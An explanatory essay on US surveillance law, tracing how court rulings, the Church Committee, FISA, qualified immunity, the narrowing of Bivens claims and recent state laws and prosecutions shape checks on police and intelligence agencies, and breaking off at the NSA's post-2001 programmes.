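# Government Surveillance, AI and the Weakening of Legal Checks on Police and Intelligence Agencies

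## Spying scandals and the legal checks they produced, 1928 to 1978

Government surveillance is the collection, by police and intelligence agencies, of information about what people say and write, whom they meet and where they go. Agencies use it to solve crimes, catch foreign spies and prevent attacks. In the United States, the Constitution and later statutes limit who may watch whom, and on what grounds. AI has changed how agencies do this work. Cameras log passing license plates, software picks a face out of millions of photographs, and language models (AI systems that read and write text) get through more documents than human staff could. Could a government free itself from its legal limits if it had these tools, far more money for enforcement, officers who seldom faced lawsuits, and judges with less power to stop them? There are arguments for each of these changes, and the worry is about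 their combined effect.

Four main checks restrain police and intelligence agencies. Judges must approve many searches in advance. People can sue officers who wrong them, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Congress controls federal spending, because the Constitution requires a law before money can leave the Treasury. Watchdogs inside the government, such as inspectors general (officials who audit and investigate their own agencies), look for abuse and report it.

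The judges' role comes from the Fourth Amendment of 1791, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A warrant is a judge's written permission for a search or an arrest. The judge may grant it only on probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to expect to find a crime or evidence of one, and it must name what officers may search or seize. When police break these rules, courts often bar prosecutors from using what the police found, which is called suppression of evidence. But the warrant rules apply only if the government's act counts as a "search". If it doesn't, officers need neither a judge's permission nor a reason, so much of the legal fight has been over what counts as a search.

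### From Olmstead to Katz

During Prohibition, federal agents who suspected Roy Olmstead of bootlegging tapped his telephones without a warrant, from the basement of his office building and from the streets near his home. The U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) that this was not a search, because the agents had only listened, without entering his property or taking anything. The majority reasoned that the wires beyond Olmstead's walls were no more part of his house than the highways beside them. The tapping also broke state law, but that made no difference because, as Justia's *Electronic Surveillance and the Fourth Amendment* explains, courts suppressed evidence only when officers had violated the Constitution.

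Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting, called wiretapping a "dirty business". Justice Louis Brandeis made the argument that lasted, which the National Constitution Center, a museum and education body, summarises as a call to adapt old principles to new technology so that people kept at least as much privacy as the founders had given them. Brandeis expected that officials would one day be able to read the papers in a locked drawer without opening it.

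The Supreme Court rejected the *Olmstead* reasoning almost forty years later, in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded Charles Katz passing on bets across state lines. The lower court applied *Olmstead* and found that there had been no search because no agent had entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Fourth Amendment protects people rather than places and that it makes no constitutional difference whether a microphone pierces a wall.

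Justice John Marshall Harlan supplied the test that courts still use. A person must actually expect privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable. Courts also still consider trespass on property, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2012 (Teaching American History, *Katz v. US*). Harlan added that whatever a person exposes to the plain view of outsiders gets no protection, a limit that mattered a great deal later.

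Congress responded in 1968 with a wiretap statute, usually known as Title III. It let police tap a phone to investigate certain listed crimes if a judge found probable cause and the police explained why ordinary methods had failed or would fail. Each order lasted for a limited time. But the statute also provided that nothing in it should limit the President's constitutional power to protect the nation against attack or overthrow. Successive administrations had cited that power to justify tapping phones since the 1940s.

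### The Keith case

The theory reached the Supreme Court through a bombing case. Prosecutors charged Plamondon with dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and two others with conspiring with him to destroy government property. The defendants asked whether the government had eavesdropped on them. It had done so without a warrant, and Attorney General John Mitchell swore that the taps were necessary to protect the country from "domestic organizations" trying to subvert the government. The trial judge, Damon Keith, ordered prosecutors to hand over Plamondon's conversations. The government asked a higher court to overturn that order, so the case is named for the trial court, but lawyers call it *Keith* after the judge.

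Mitchell's department had serious arguments against needing a warrant. It wanted intelligence rather than evidence for a trial, so it argued that rules written for criminal cases fitted badly. It also argued that judges lacked the training to weigh such threats, and that secrets might leak if a judge, a clerk, a stenographer and perhaps a bailiff learned of them. If courts had to have a role, it wanted them to review taps afterwards and strike down only clear abuses. Bombings were a serious concern at the time, and the government counted 1,562 incidents in the first half of 1971, though the defence replied that many of them were frivolous.

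In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government without a dissent. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, conceded that the government's position had "pragmatic force" and that a judge might readily have approved this tap. But he wrote that investigators should not be the only ones who decide when to use wiretaps, least of all against political opponents, whom governments tend to suspect. He added that judges regularly deal with hard questions, and that if senior officials cannot explain a threat to a court, one may doubt that they have probable cause. Reviewing taps afterwards would not be enough, because courts would never review those that led to no prosecution.

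Justice William Douglas, agreeing in a separate opinion, explained why warrants matter so much for secret surveillance. Lawsuits can deter illegal arrests because the person arrested knows about the arrest. Someone whose phone the FBI has secretly tapped usually doesn't know and so cannot sue. Suppressing the evidence is also little deterrent if the agency never meant to go to trial. That leaves the judge who must approve the tap in advance. Douglas cited figures from Senator Edward Kennedy showing that taps without a warrant ran for an average of 78 to 209 days per device, compared with 13 days for court-ordered ones.

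Powell stressed that the ruling covered only domestic threats and left open what a President might do about foreign powers and their agents. He suggested that Congress could set looser standards for security cases and send the warrant applications to a specially designated court. A week later, *Laird v. Tatum* showed how little ordinary lawsuits could do to check surveillance. The justices voted five to four to throw out a suit over the Army's files on civilian protesters, because the plaintiffs could point to no specific harm beyond the chill on their own activities.

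### What the agencies had been doing

The scale of it came out in 1975, when the Senate set up a committee of eleven under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Its staff examined some 800 witnesses and collected about 110,000 pages of documents. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) gave these counts, among others:

| Agency | Activity | Years | Scale |
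|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Kept domestic intelligence files at headquarters | to 1975 | over 500,000 files, 65,000 of them new in 1972 |
| FBI | Opened and photographed first-class letters | 1940–1966 | at least 130,000 letters |
| CIA | Opened and photographed first-class letters | 1953–1973 | nearly 250,000 letters, and an index of about 1.5 million names |
| CIA | Ran Operation CHAOS, a hunt for foreign influence on protest | 1967–1973 | some 300,000 names in a computer index |
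| Army | Kept files on civilians | mid-1960s–1971 | an estimated 100,000 Americans |
| Internal Revenue Service | Kept intelligence files, and chose some tax targets for their politics | 1969–1973 | more than 11,000 people and groups |

Many of the targets had done nothing illegal. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organisation, for more than twenty-five years to see whether it had Communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that it tended to avoid them. Army agents went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because a local dissident might be there.

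The FBI also went beyond surveillance with COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", which ran from 1956 to 1971 and borrowed methods from wartime work against foreign spies. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counted 2,370 approved actions against five sets of targets: the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, black nationalists and the New Left. The Bureau had no clear definition of "New Left", which it treated as more or less an attitude. Some of the actions were silly, such as mailing *Reader's Digest* reprints to college administrators, but others were vicious. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people fired, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers, which could have got them killed.

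FBI witnesses traced COINTELPRO to Supreme Court rulings that had made it nearly impossible to prosecute Communist Party members. With few prosecutions possible, the Bureau turned to covert methods that no court would review.

Its best-known target was Martin Luther King, whom the FBI tried to "neutralize" from late 1963 until his death in 1968. After his "I Have a Dream" speech at the March on Washington, the FBI's intelligence division rated him the country's most dangerous and effective black leader. Agents hid microphones in his hotel rooms and mailed him a tape of the recordings, with a note that King and his advisers read as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. By 1968 headquarters feared that he might become a "messiah" who would unify black nationalists, and that he might one day give up non-violence. He had not given it up, and the Church Committee concluded that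 agents were attacking him as insurance in case he did.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, ran the largest collection programme, SHAMROCK. It began in August 1945, before the NSA existed, when Army officers asked three telegraph companies to keep supplying messages as they had during the war. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* reports that company lawyers advised that the plan was illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed on condition that the Attorney General personally protect them from lawsuits. Two of them then handed over nearly all their international traffic for about thirty years, and never learned that the NSA was reading Americans' telegrams as well as those of foreign targets.

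A second NSA programme, MINARET, searched the agency's intercepts for particular people. Between 1967 and 1973 other agencies, chiefly the FBI, sent in about 1,200 American names from the antiwar and civil rights movements to learn whether foreign governments were behind the unrest. The programme produced around 2,000 reports and no evidence of significant foreign control. Staff kept the most sensitive reports out of the normal files and left the agency's name off them. The names stayed secret until an appeal by the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University, led to the release of some. They included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali, the humour columnist Art Buchwald, and two senators, Howard Baker and Frank Church, who both later sat on the committee that investigated the programme.

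Court cases helped end MINARET in the autumn of 1973. After *Keith*, Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the watch list was legally questionable, and the agency feared that a pending criminal case would force it to reveal the list in public. But no statute forbade the practice and no court had ruled on it, so a President could have ordered the NSA to resume it at any time, as the Church Committee pointed out.

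The FBI's domestic intelligence work was partly effective. Informants warned of plans to ambush police officers and to dynamite two city blocks, and a check of Bureau files helped to uncover a plot to kill a visiting head of state. The broad programmes did much worse. Congress's auditors estimated that of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, 1.3 percent ended in a conviction and about 2 percent gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI reasonably objected that the auditors had concentrated on individuals rather than groups, but the auditors replied that their sample of group files supported the same conclusion.

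The Church Committee wanted to limit domestic intelligence to investigating conduct, particularly violence and spying, rather than abolish it. In the letter that opens the committee's report, Church blamed no party or President for the excesses, which he traced to a failure to apply checks and balances to intelligence. The record supports him. Few cases reached judges, and victims who did not know what had happened to them could not sue. Congress seldom asked how the agencies spent the money it gave them. When the FBI told members of a House appropriations subcommittee something about two of the COINTELPRO programmes, nobody asked to hear more. Supervision within the executive branch was also weak. One former Attorney General testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another that he could not have stopped it anyway.

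### What Congress built

The Privacy Act came first, in December 1974, a few weeks before the Senate created Church's committee. Watergate and earlier Senate hearings on Army files had helped bring it about. The Act covers records about citizens and permanent residents that a federal agency can look up by name or number. An agency may keep only what it needs for a lawful purpose, and it must publish a notice describing each collection of these records. It may not keep records of how people use their First Amendment rights, such as speech and assembly, unless a statute or the person allows it or the records fall within authorised law enforcement work. People can see their own files and ask for corrections.

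The Privacy Act's most important rule for pooled data bars an agency from passing a record to another agency without the person's written consent, subject to a list of exceptions. The widest exception is for a "routine use", which the agency must have announced in advance and which must be compatible with the reason it collected the information. The officials who want to share the data decide first whether a use is compatible, and the courts decide how broadly that word can be read. Law enforcement agencies can also exempt many of their record systems from parts of the Act, and someone who sues for damages must prove that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully.

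Congress applied Powell's suggestion to wiretaps against spies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a secret court of seven sitting federal judges selected by the Chief Justice. A federal officer applies to the court with the Attorney General's approval. A senior national security official certifies that the surveillance seeks foreign intelligence that normal methods would not obtain, and the application sets out how the agency will limit what it keeps and shares about Americans. The judge must then find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or is about to use, the line to be tapped.

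Unlike an ordinary warrant, this does not require the government to show that a foreign official has committed any crime. The standard is stricter for citizens and permanent residents. The government generally has to tie them to something like spying, sabotage or terrorism on a foreign power's behalf, and the judge may not base that finding solely on speech or association that the First Amendment protects.

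No one argued against the government's applications. Police also apply for ordinary warrants without an opponent present, as Powell had noted in *Keith*. But the target of a criminal wiretap is normally notified once it ends and can challenge it at trial, whereas the target of an intelligence wiretap usually never learns of it. If prosecutors do use the material, the trial judge can review the application without showing it to the defence. Only the government could appeal a refusal, and until 2015 the statute provided for no outside lawyer to oppose a request. The system therefore relies on the judge's scepticism and the government's honesty in applying.

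The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 repealed the 1968 paragraph on presidential power. Within the Act's scope, the government could now conduct electronic surveillance only under the Act or the criminal wiretap law. Officials who bypassed these laws committed a crime, and Americans whom they tapped illegally could sue. Much of what the NSA intercepted overseas fell outside the Act's scope, however, and in 2008 Congress added Section 702, which allowed collection of foreigners' messages without individual warrants.

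Other reforms were weaker. The Senate and the House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. Attorney General Edward Levi wrote guidelines in 1976 that tied the FBI's domestic security investigations to evidence of crime or violence, but Congress never passed the statutory charter that the Church Committee wanted for the Bureau, so later Attorneys General could rewrite the guidelines. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created independent inspectors general in a dozen agencies, but the Justice Department and the CIA did not get theirs until about a decade later.

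### Records in other people's hands

While Congress was adding protections, the Supreme Court left a large category of information unprotected. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), Treasury agents investigating an illegal whiskey business had used faulty subpoenas to get a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he could not challenge the subpoenas, because the records belonged to the banks and a customer who gives information to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass it to the government.

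In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a robber had been making threatening calls to his victim, and the police, without a warrant, asked the phone company to record the numbers their suspect dialled from home. The Court ruled that this was not a search, because callers know that the company sees the numbers they dial and so cannot reasonably expect to keep them private. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that people don't really choose to take this risk because they can hardly live without a telephone.

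The result, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, is that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. The doctrine follows quite directly from Harlan's remark about things exposed to outsiders, and it made some sense for a bank slip or a list of phone numbers. Congress restored part of the lost protection by statute, starting with bank records in 1978. But the doctrine remained in force as companies came to hold people's movements, messages and searches. The Court did not begin to limit it seriously until 2018, and limited it further in 2026.

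### The check nobody wrote down

The need for staff also limited surveillance throughout this period, though no statute imposed that limit. In a random sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases, 83 percent involved informants and only 5 percent involved electronic surveillance. Someone had to recruit, pay and meet each informant and type up what they reported. The Bureau budgeted over $7 million for this work in fiscal 1976, more than twice what it spent on informants against organised crime.

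Wiretaps also took a lot of labour. The average court-ordered tap in 1970 picked up 44 people and 655 conversations. More than half of the conversations were innocent, and officers had to work out which. An agency that wanted to follow ten times as many people needed roughly ten times as many staff, at a cost per person that researchers have since tried to estimate. This limit protected people who were lower priorities for the Bureau, but not King or anyone else it cared enough about.

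Under SHAMROCK, the NSA's staff at first sorted telegrams by hand, from microfilm and paper tape. In the 1960s two of the telegraph companies switched to magnetic tape, and the agency began copying the tapes and sorting them electronically to pick out the messages of people on its watch lists. Analysts still had to read the selected messages, which came to about 150,000 a month in the programme's last years.

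## Suing and prosecuting officers, 1961 to 2026

Lawsuits work better against illegal arrests than against secret wiretaps, as Justice Douglas pointed out in *Keith*, because people know when they have been arrested. How far a suit or prosecution gets depends a lot on who employs the officer. Suits against state and local police became common after 1961, and the Supreme Court then gave the police a strong defence. People could sue federal officers under ordinary state law until Congress largely ended such suits in 1988. Damages suits based on the Constitution, which the Court first allowed against federal officers in 1971, have almost disappeared, so several states are now trying to replace them.

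### Section 1983 and qualified immunity

Congress passed the law now called Section 1983 in 1871, when the Ku Klux Klan was attacking Black Southerners and state officials often allowed the attacks. The law lets a person sue anyone who uses state authority to violate their constitutional rights. Few people used it for ninety years, partly because an officer who broke state law arguably wasn't using the state's authority.

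In *Monroe v. Pape* (1961), James Monroe alleged that thirteen Chicago police officers had broken into his home early one morning without a warrant, made him and his wife stand naked in the living room, ransacked every room, and held him for ten hours without bringing him before a judge. Illinois law already forbade all this, but the Supreme Court held that he could still sue the officers in federal court, because an officer who misuses power that the state gave him is still using the state's power.

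In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the Supreme Court gave officers a defence against suits for damages. Police in Jackson, Mississippi, had arrested fifteen clergymen, black and white, who tried to use a segregated waiting room at a bus station. The Court had since ruled that the state could not apply its breach-of-peace law to people who did this. It now held that officers who had acted in good faith and with probable cause did not have to pay merely because a court later found the law they were enforcing unconstitutional. Otherwise, Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned, a policeman would have to choose between neglecting his duty and paying damages.

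Whether an officer acted in good faith depends on what was in the officer's mind, which often takes a trial to establish. In *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), an Air Force analyst who had lost his job after telling Congress about cost overruns sued aides of President Nixon, and the Supreme Court replaced the good-faith test with an objective one. Officials now have qualified immunity unless they violated "clearly established" rights that a reasonable person would have known about. In practice judges usually look for an earlier decision, from the Supreme Court or their own appeals court, that condemned much the same conduct. Under *Harlow*, even a malicious officer can be immune if no such decision exists.

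*Pearson v. Callahan* (2009) then let judges grant immunity without deciding whether the officer had violated the Constitution. This saves courts from writing long opinions on points that won't change the result. But the law can stay unclear indefinitely, because a judge who skips the question leaves no ruling on it for the next victim to cite.

A Georgia case about email shows how the two rules combine when a technology is new. Charles Rehberg, an accountant, had sent anonymous faxes criticising a local hospital. He sued a district attorney's investigator and prosecutors under the Fourth Amendment, alleging that they had used subpoenas to get his emails from his internet provider as a favour to the hospital. In *Rehberg v. Paulk* (2010), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia found no binding decision that people keep a right to privacy in emails stored by a provider,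 so the officials were immune on that claim whether or not they had carried out an illegal search. The court then used *Pearson* to leave the constitutional question open, noting that the Supreme Court had just urged caution about new technology in a case on police pagers. By then, email had been in wide use for about fifteen years. Later that year, an appeals court in another region held that police need a warrant to read stored email, but that decision did not bind Georgia's officials.

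Officers have the same advantage with any search tool that judges have not yet considered. The advantage is weaker if they use the tool in a way that breaks an established rule. A Kentucky court, for example, has denied immunity to a detective in a case over a face match.

### Who pays

Supporters of immunity argue mainly that officers might hesitate in an emergency, or never take the job, if they could lose their homes over a mistake. Officers often have only seconds to decide whether to use force, a decision that judges then have months to review. The Court in *Harlow* was also concerned about the expense of litigation and the time and attention it takes from officials' work.

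To test the first of these fears, Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, gathered records for *Police Indemnification* (2014) on about 9,225 civil rights cases that ended in payments to plaintiffs between 2006 and 2011 in 44 of the largest US jurisdictions. Officers contributed in 0.41 percent of the cases and paid 0.02 percent of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received, and their employers paid the rest. James Pfander, Alexander Reinert and Schwartz similarly found in *The Myth of Personal Liability* (2020) that the government paid well over 99 percent of the cost of successful claims against federal prison staff.

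These figures greatly weaken the argument about personal ruin, although employers could in principle stop paying. They don't weaken the argument about distraction. The split-second argument is sound for an officer facing a gun, but it hardly applies to surveillance, because an investigator who drafts a subpoena or searches a database usually has time to ask a lawyer.

Schwartz also found that qualified immunity ends fewer suits than its critics tend to assume. *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017) examined 979 cases in five federal districts in which defendants could have raised the defense, and judges dismissed 38 of them (3.9 percent) on that ground. Her count could not include people who never found a lawyer. Amar and Mazzone conclude in *The Illinois Bivens Act* (2025) that neither a reasonable officer nor the victim should bear the cost of the government's mistakes. If immunity were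 abolished, they expect governments would have to cover their officers' liability, because otherwise nobody would work for them.

### The closing of Bivens claims

Section 1983 covers only state and local officers, and Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal ones. When federal narcotics agents searched Webster Bivens's apartment and arrested him without a warrant, he therefore had no federal statute to sue under. In 1971 the Supreme Court let him sue under the Fourth Amendment itself. Justice John Marshall Harlan, concurring, wrote that for people in Bivens's position it was "damages or nothing". A court order to stop future misconduct doesn't help much once the agents have left. In 1983 the Court refused to grant such an order to a man Los Angeles police had choked, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again.

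The Court recognised two more such claims, in 1979 and 1980, and then stopped. Three decisions did most of the damage:

- In *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), men whom the government had detained in harsh conditions after the attacks of 11 September 2001 sued senior officials. The Court held that any case differing in a meaningful way from the first three was a new kind of claim, which judges should hesitate to allow, and more so where national security was involved.
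- In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), a Border Patrol agent had shot an unarmed fifteen-year-old across the Mexican border. The Court held, five to four, that the boy's parents could not sue.
- In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border said that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground on his own property. That was an ordinary claim of excessive force under the Fourth Amendment, much like Bivens's. The Court rejected it, holding that judges must stay out if there is any reason to think Congress better placed to provide a remedy. It counted the Border Patrol's own complaints procedure as an adequate alternative, although it offers victims no money.

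In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025) the Supreme Court also refused to let a prisoner sue guards who he said had beaten him. It will decide another Bivens case in the term that began in October 2026, and the ruling may limit such suits further, according to Just Security's *Collateral Accountability*.

The legal distinction between local and federal officers can make little sense. De La Hoz (2026) reports in *This Maine Lawsuit is Testing the Boundaries of Suing Federal Immigration Agents* that after police cleared protesters from Lafayette Square, beside the White House, in 2020, judges let claims against the local police go ahead but dismissed those against federal officers, even though some of the officers had been standing side by side.

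Victims can still sue the United States itself under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers ordinary wrongs such as assault. But Stark (2025), in *State-Created Damages Remedies Against Federal Officials*, notes that the Act allows no jury or punitive damages and exempts acts that involve official discretion, which can include much police work. It also doesn't cover violations of the Constitution as such, so someone whom agents targeted for their opinions may have no claim.

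The Supreme Court kept this route from narrowing in *Martin v. United States* (2025), a case about an FBI raid on the wrong house in Atlanta. A lower court had ruled that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts valid federal law above state law, protected the government from the suit. The justices unanimously disagreed, and noted that they had generally understood that protection as a defence to state criminal charges.

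An Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot Renée Good dead in her car in Minneapolis in January 2026. Her family had planned to use the Tort Claims Act. They sued the United States, the officer and other officials that autumn, according to Law360's *Family Of Renée Good Sues Feds Over Fatal ICE Shooting*.

### State laws against federal officers

The idea that states might fill the gap is old. For most of American history, people sued federal officers under ordinary state law, as they would sue a neighbour for trespass. In 1821 New York's highest court made a US marshal pay for property he had seized under a void court-martial order. In 1988 Congress passed the Westfall Act, which required nearly all such claims to be brought under the Tort Claims Act but made an exception for suits "brought for a violation of the Constitution of the United States".

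In 1987 Akhil Amar, a law professor, proposed a model state law that would let people sue federal officers. He adapted the wording of Section 1983, the federal law used to sue state officers, and called his version "converse 1983". He drew on Alexander Hamilton's argument that if one government invades the people's rights, they can use the other to remedy the violation. Hardly anyone acted on the proposal until 2025, although a few states already had laws broad enough to allow such suits.

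| State | Law | Whom people can sue |
|---|---|---|
| California | Bane Act, over 30 years old | Anyone who interferes with constitutional rights by threat, intimidation or coercion |
| Maine | Civil Rights Act, over 30 years old | Anyone who interferes with them by force, threats or similar conduct |
| Illinois | Illinois Bivens Act, signed December 2025 | People taking part in civil immigration enforcement |
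| New York | New York State Bivens Act, passed May 2026 | Federal, state and local officers |
| Maryland | In force from October 2026 | Anyone acting with official authority |

Connecticut, Vermont and Oregon have also passed laws, and a similar bill has passed California's Senate. The laws differ on immunity. Courts accept qualified immunity as a defence under Maine's law but not under California's Bane Act, and the Illinois law expressly keeps it.

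Nobody yet knows whether these laws will work against federal agents. Juan Sebastián Carvajal-Muñoz, a civil engineer with a valid visa, is suing under Maine's law. He alleges that agents smashed his car window on his way to work, refused to look at the visa, locked him in a cell in another state and released him that night about a hundred miles from home. In California, a print shop owner is suing postal officials who seized boxes of protest masks in 2020. A trial judge dismissed his case under the Westfall Act, and by July 2026 the appeals court had not ruled.

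Both cases depend on how far the Westfall Act's exception reaches. The Justice Department is likely to argue that it preserves only Bivens claims. One federal appeals court took that view in 2024, but analysed the point only briefly because the plaintiff had not argued it. Stark (2026), in *Can State Law Remedy Constitutional Violations by Federal Officers?*, argues that the exception's wording covers any suit over a constitutional violation, and cites Justin Walker, a federal appeals judge who leaned the same way in 2023. The text seems to favour Stark, although the Supreme Court has sometimes described the exception in passing as one for Bivens claims.

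### The suit against Illinois

The Justice Department (2025) sued Illinois within two weeks of the governor signing its law. It argued that a state may not regulate the federal government or discriminate against it, and that the law did both by exposing immigration officers to "ruinous liability" for doing their jobs. It also said officers already faced a wave of harassment and violence, and that the law penalised them for protecting their identities.

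That last complaint has some basis. A court setting punitive damages under the Illinois law must consider whether the officer wore a face covering or drove a car without Illinois plates, neither of which the Constitution forbids. The package also bars civil arrests within 1,000 feet of a state courthouse.

Vikram Amar (Akhil's brother) and Jason Mazzone supported the general idea and wanted the governor to sign the bill, but they had warned that courts would strike down both the courthouse zone and the right to sue federal officers for violating the Illinois constitution. They also thought that limiting the law to immigration made it look like an attack on a policy the state disliked.

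The argument that states may let people sue federal officers for constitutional violations draws on *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). The Supreme Court decided that a national bank was constitutional before ruling that Maryland could not tax it. On this reading, federal supremacy protects only lawful federal acts, so an officer who violates the Constitution loses that protection. The argument is strong when a court has already found a violation. It is weaker against the Justice Department's practical objection that officers who acted lawfully would also be sued and have to defend themselves.

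On 19 August 2026 Judge David Dugan refused to dismiss the case. According to Law & Crime, he found that the government had "plausibly pled" both unlawful regulation and unlawful discrimination. At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed. The law remains in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. State of Illinois* shows that the government must file its main motion by 14 December 2026. Written arguments run to March 2027, and the judge has set a trial for January 2028 if those don't settle the case. New York's law treats federal, state and local officers alike, which avoids the most obvious objection to the Illinois law.

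States have had much less success when they try to regulate how federal agents work. California required them to wear visible identification. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked that rule in April 2026, reasoning that a state cannot directly regulate federal operations even if it applies the same rule to its own officers. In October the court ruled that California could not use the law to make federal agents wear state-approved badges, as Bilyk (2026) reports in *CA can't prosecute ICE agents who don't wear visible badges*. On 17 November a federal judge permanently barred the state from enforcing against federal officers four provisions on masks, identification and related agency policies.

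A judge in Connecticut reached a similar result that month. Police1's *Federal court blocks enforcement of Conn. law regulating ICE agents* (2026) quotes Judge Vernon Oliver as saying that no state can obstruct authorised federal officers or shut the federal government out of powers that the Constitution gives it. These decisions don't settle whether New York's or Maryland's law is valid, because a suit for damages over an unconstitutional arrest adds no new rule for agents to follow.

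### When a state prosecutes a federal officer

States have also charged federal officers with crimes since at least the early 1800s. The State Democracy Research Initiative at the University of Wisconsin gives examples ranging from reckless driving by postal workers to bitter disputes over slavery, Prohibition and desegregation. Federal officers can claim Supremacy Clause immunity as a defense. In the leading case, from 1890, the Supreme Court freed a deputy marshal whom California had held for murder. He had shot a man who was attacking the justice he was guarding.

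Courts deciding whether the immunity applies ask first whether federal law authorised what the officer was doing, and then whether the conduct was necessary and proper to that duty, or the officer reasonably believed it was. An officer with a plausible case for the defence may move the prosecution to federal court, where a judge normally decides on immunity before any trial. County prosecutors still run the case under state law, and the President cannot pardon a conviction.

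Two prosecutions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, are now testing this. Both came out of Operation Metro Surge, an immigration crackdown in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, sent thousands of agents to the area.

On 5 February 2026, ICE agent Gregory Morgan was driving back to base in an unmarked rental car on the shoulder of Highway 62. A couple in a Cadillac, who had no way of knowing that he was an agent, moved over to block him. In April, prosecutors charged Morgan with two counts of second-degree assault, alleging that he pulled alongside the couple and pointed his gun at them.

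Morgan told a federal judge in October that he drew the pistol for about five seconds, didn't point it, and shouted "Police! Back off!" He said the Cadillac had braked in front of him and he had missed it by inches. According to MPR News' *ICE agent charged with assault says he feared for his safety* (2026), he had spent the day being harassed and answering calls from agents surrounded by protesters. Traffic video shows the Cadillac crossing the edge line twice. The Miami Herald reports that his lawyer also relies on ICE's force policy, which, unlike Minnesota law, doesn't require an officer to retreat.

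Morgan's best argument on the first step is that he was returning from an assignment as ordered. Prosecutors reply that nothing about the job made him use the shoulder. In a filing quoted by Fox News, they say he did it to avoid rush-hour traffic. The second step depends on whether he reasonably feared a collision or an attack, and whether a gun was a reasonable response to either. That looks hard for him to show if the couple's account is right, and at least arguable if his is.

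The couple invoked their right not to incriminate themselves and did not testify at the hearing. The Justice Department had indicated in a July filing that they could face charges of impeding a federal officer. Judge Nancy Brasel must first decide whether the case belongs in federal court. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *ICE agent trial* that Morgan's lawyers were still asking in mid-November for it to be heard there.

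The other defendant, Christian Castro, has a weaker claim to immunity. On 14 January he shot Julio Sosa-Celis, a Venezuelan immigrant, in the leg through the front door of a home with children inside. Castro said that Sosa-Celis and a friend had attacked him with shovels and brooms. Mitchell Hamline School of Law's highly critical *Overview of ongoing cases and investigations of individual DHS agent misconduct* describes city video that showed Castro tackling the friend, the friend and Sosa-Celis escaping into the house, and Castro then firing from the yard through the closed door. Federal prosecutors dropped their assault charges against the two men.

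The county charged Castro in May with four counts of assault and one of falsely reporting a crime. He may well have been doing authorised work when he tried to make an arrest, but firing through a closed door after the men had gone inside is hard to call necessary, and making a false report is not part of an officer's duty. Federal prosecutors have since charged him with lying to the FBI, which he denies. The administration had clearly decided not to defend everything he did, but according to reporting that the law school cites, the Justice Department overruled a prosecutor who wanted the more serious charge of violating Sosa-Celis's rights.

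In late November the general counsel of DHS, James Percival, called such state prosecutions "unconstitutional to the point of being frivolous" and wrote that states cannot regulate federal officers in the performance of their duties. Silverman, in *Top DHS Lawyer Slams States Prosecuting ICE Agents*, compares this with the usual standard, under which officers have no blanket immunity from state criminal laws that apply to everyone. Percival is right that states cannot regulate federal work, as California found out over its badge rule. But the two-step test exists to decide whether Morgan's or Castro's conduct was a lawful part of that work. A judge could end a frivolous prosecution before trial.

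Past cases give prosecutors little reason for confidence either. A federal appeals court tentatively allowed Idaho to prosecute the FBI sniper who killed Vicki Weaver during the siege at Ruby Ridge in 1992, but a new local prosecutor dropped the case and the court withdrew its ruling.

Federal and state officials who don't want a prosecution can also slow it down. Texas police arrested Castro in May, but Governor Greg Abbott did not act on Minnesota's request to hand him over. A federal judge declined to intervene because Abbott had not formally refused, and Texas released Castro in August when its 90-day limit on holding him ran out. Minnesota investigators did not arrest him until September, in Minneapolis, after he had surrendered on the federal charges.

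Federal agencies withheld evidence about the killings of Good and of Alex Pretti, a nurse whom border officers shot in January. They released it in July, after the state and county had sued for it. The investigation of Morgan went faster because the State Patrol could do it without federal interference and because the couple had filmed his license plate. In neighbouring Ramsey County, agents broke down a US citizen's door without a warrant and took him out into the snow in his underwear. The sheriff tried to identify the agents with plate readers, cameras that log passing cars, but they had changed their plates.

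## Intelligence agencies and Americans' messages, 2001 to 2026

Targets of intelligence wiretaps seldom learn of them, unlike the man in Ramsey County, who knew that agents had broken down his door. They rely on the secret court that Congress created in 1978 to review wiretap requests. In October 2001, less than a month after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass that court.

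### Around the court and back, 2001 to 2008

Under Bush's order, the NSA listened to international calls and read international emails without court approval if it believed that someone involved had ties to al-Qaeda, even when one of the people was in the United States. It also gathered records of Americans' calls and emails in bulk. The records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they had said.

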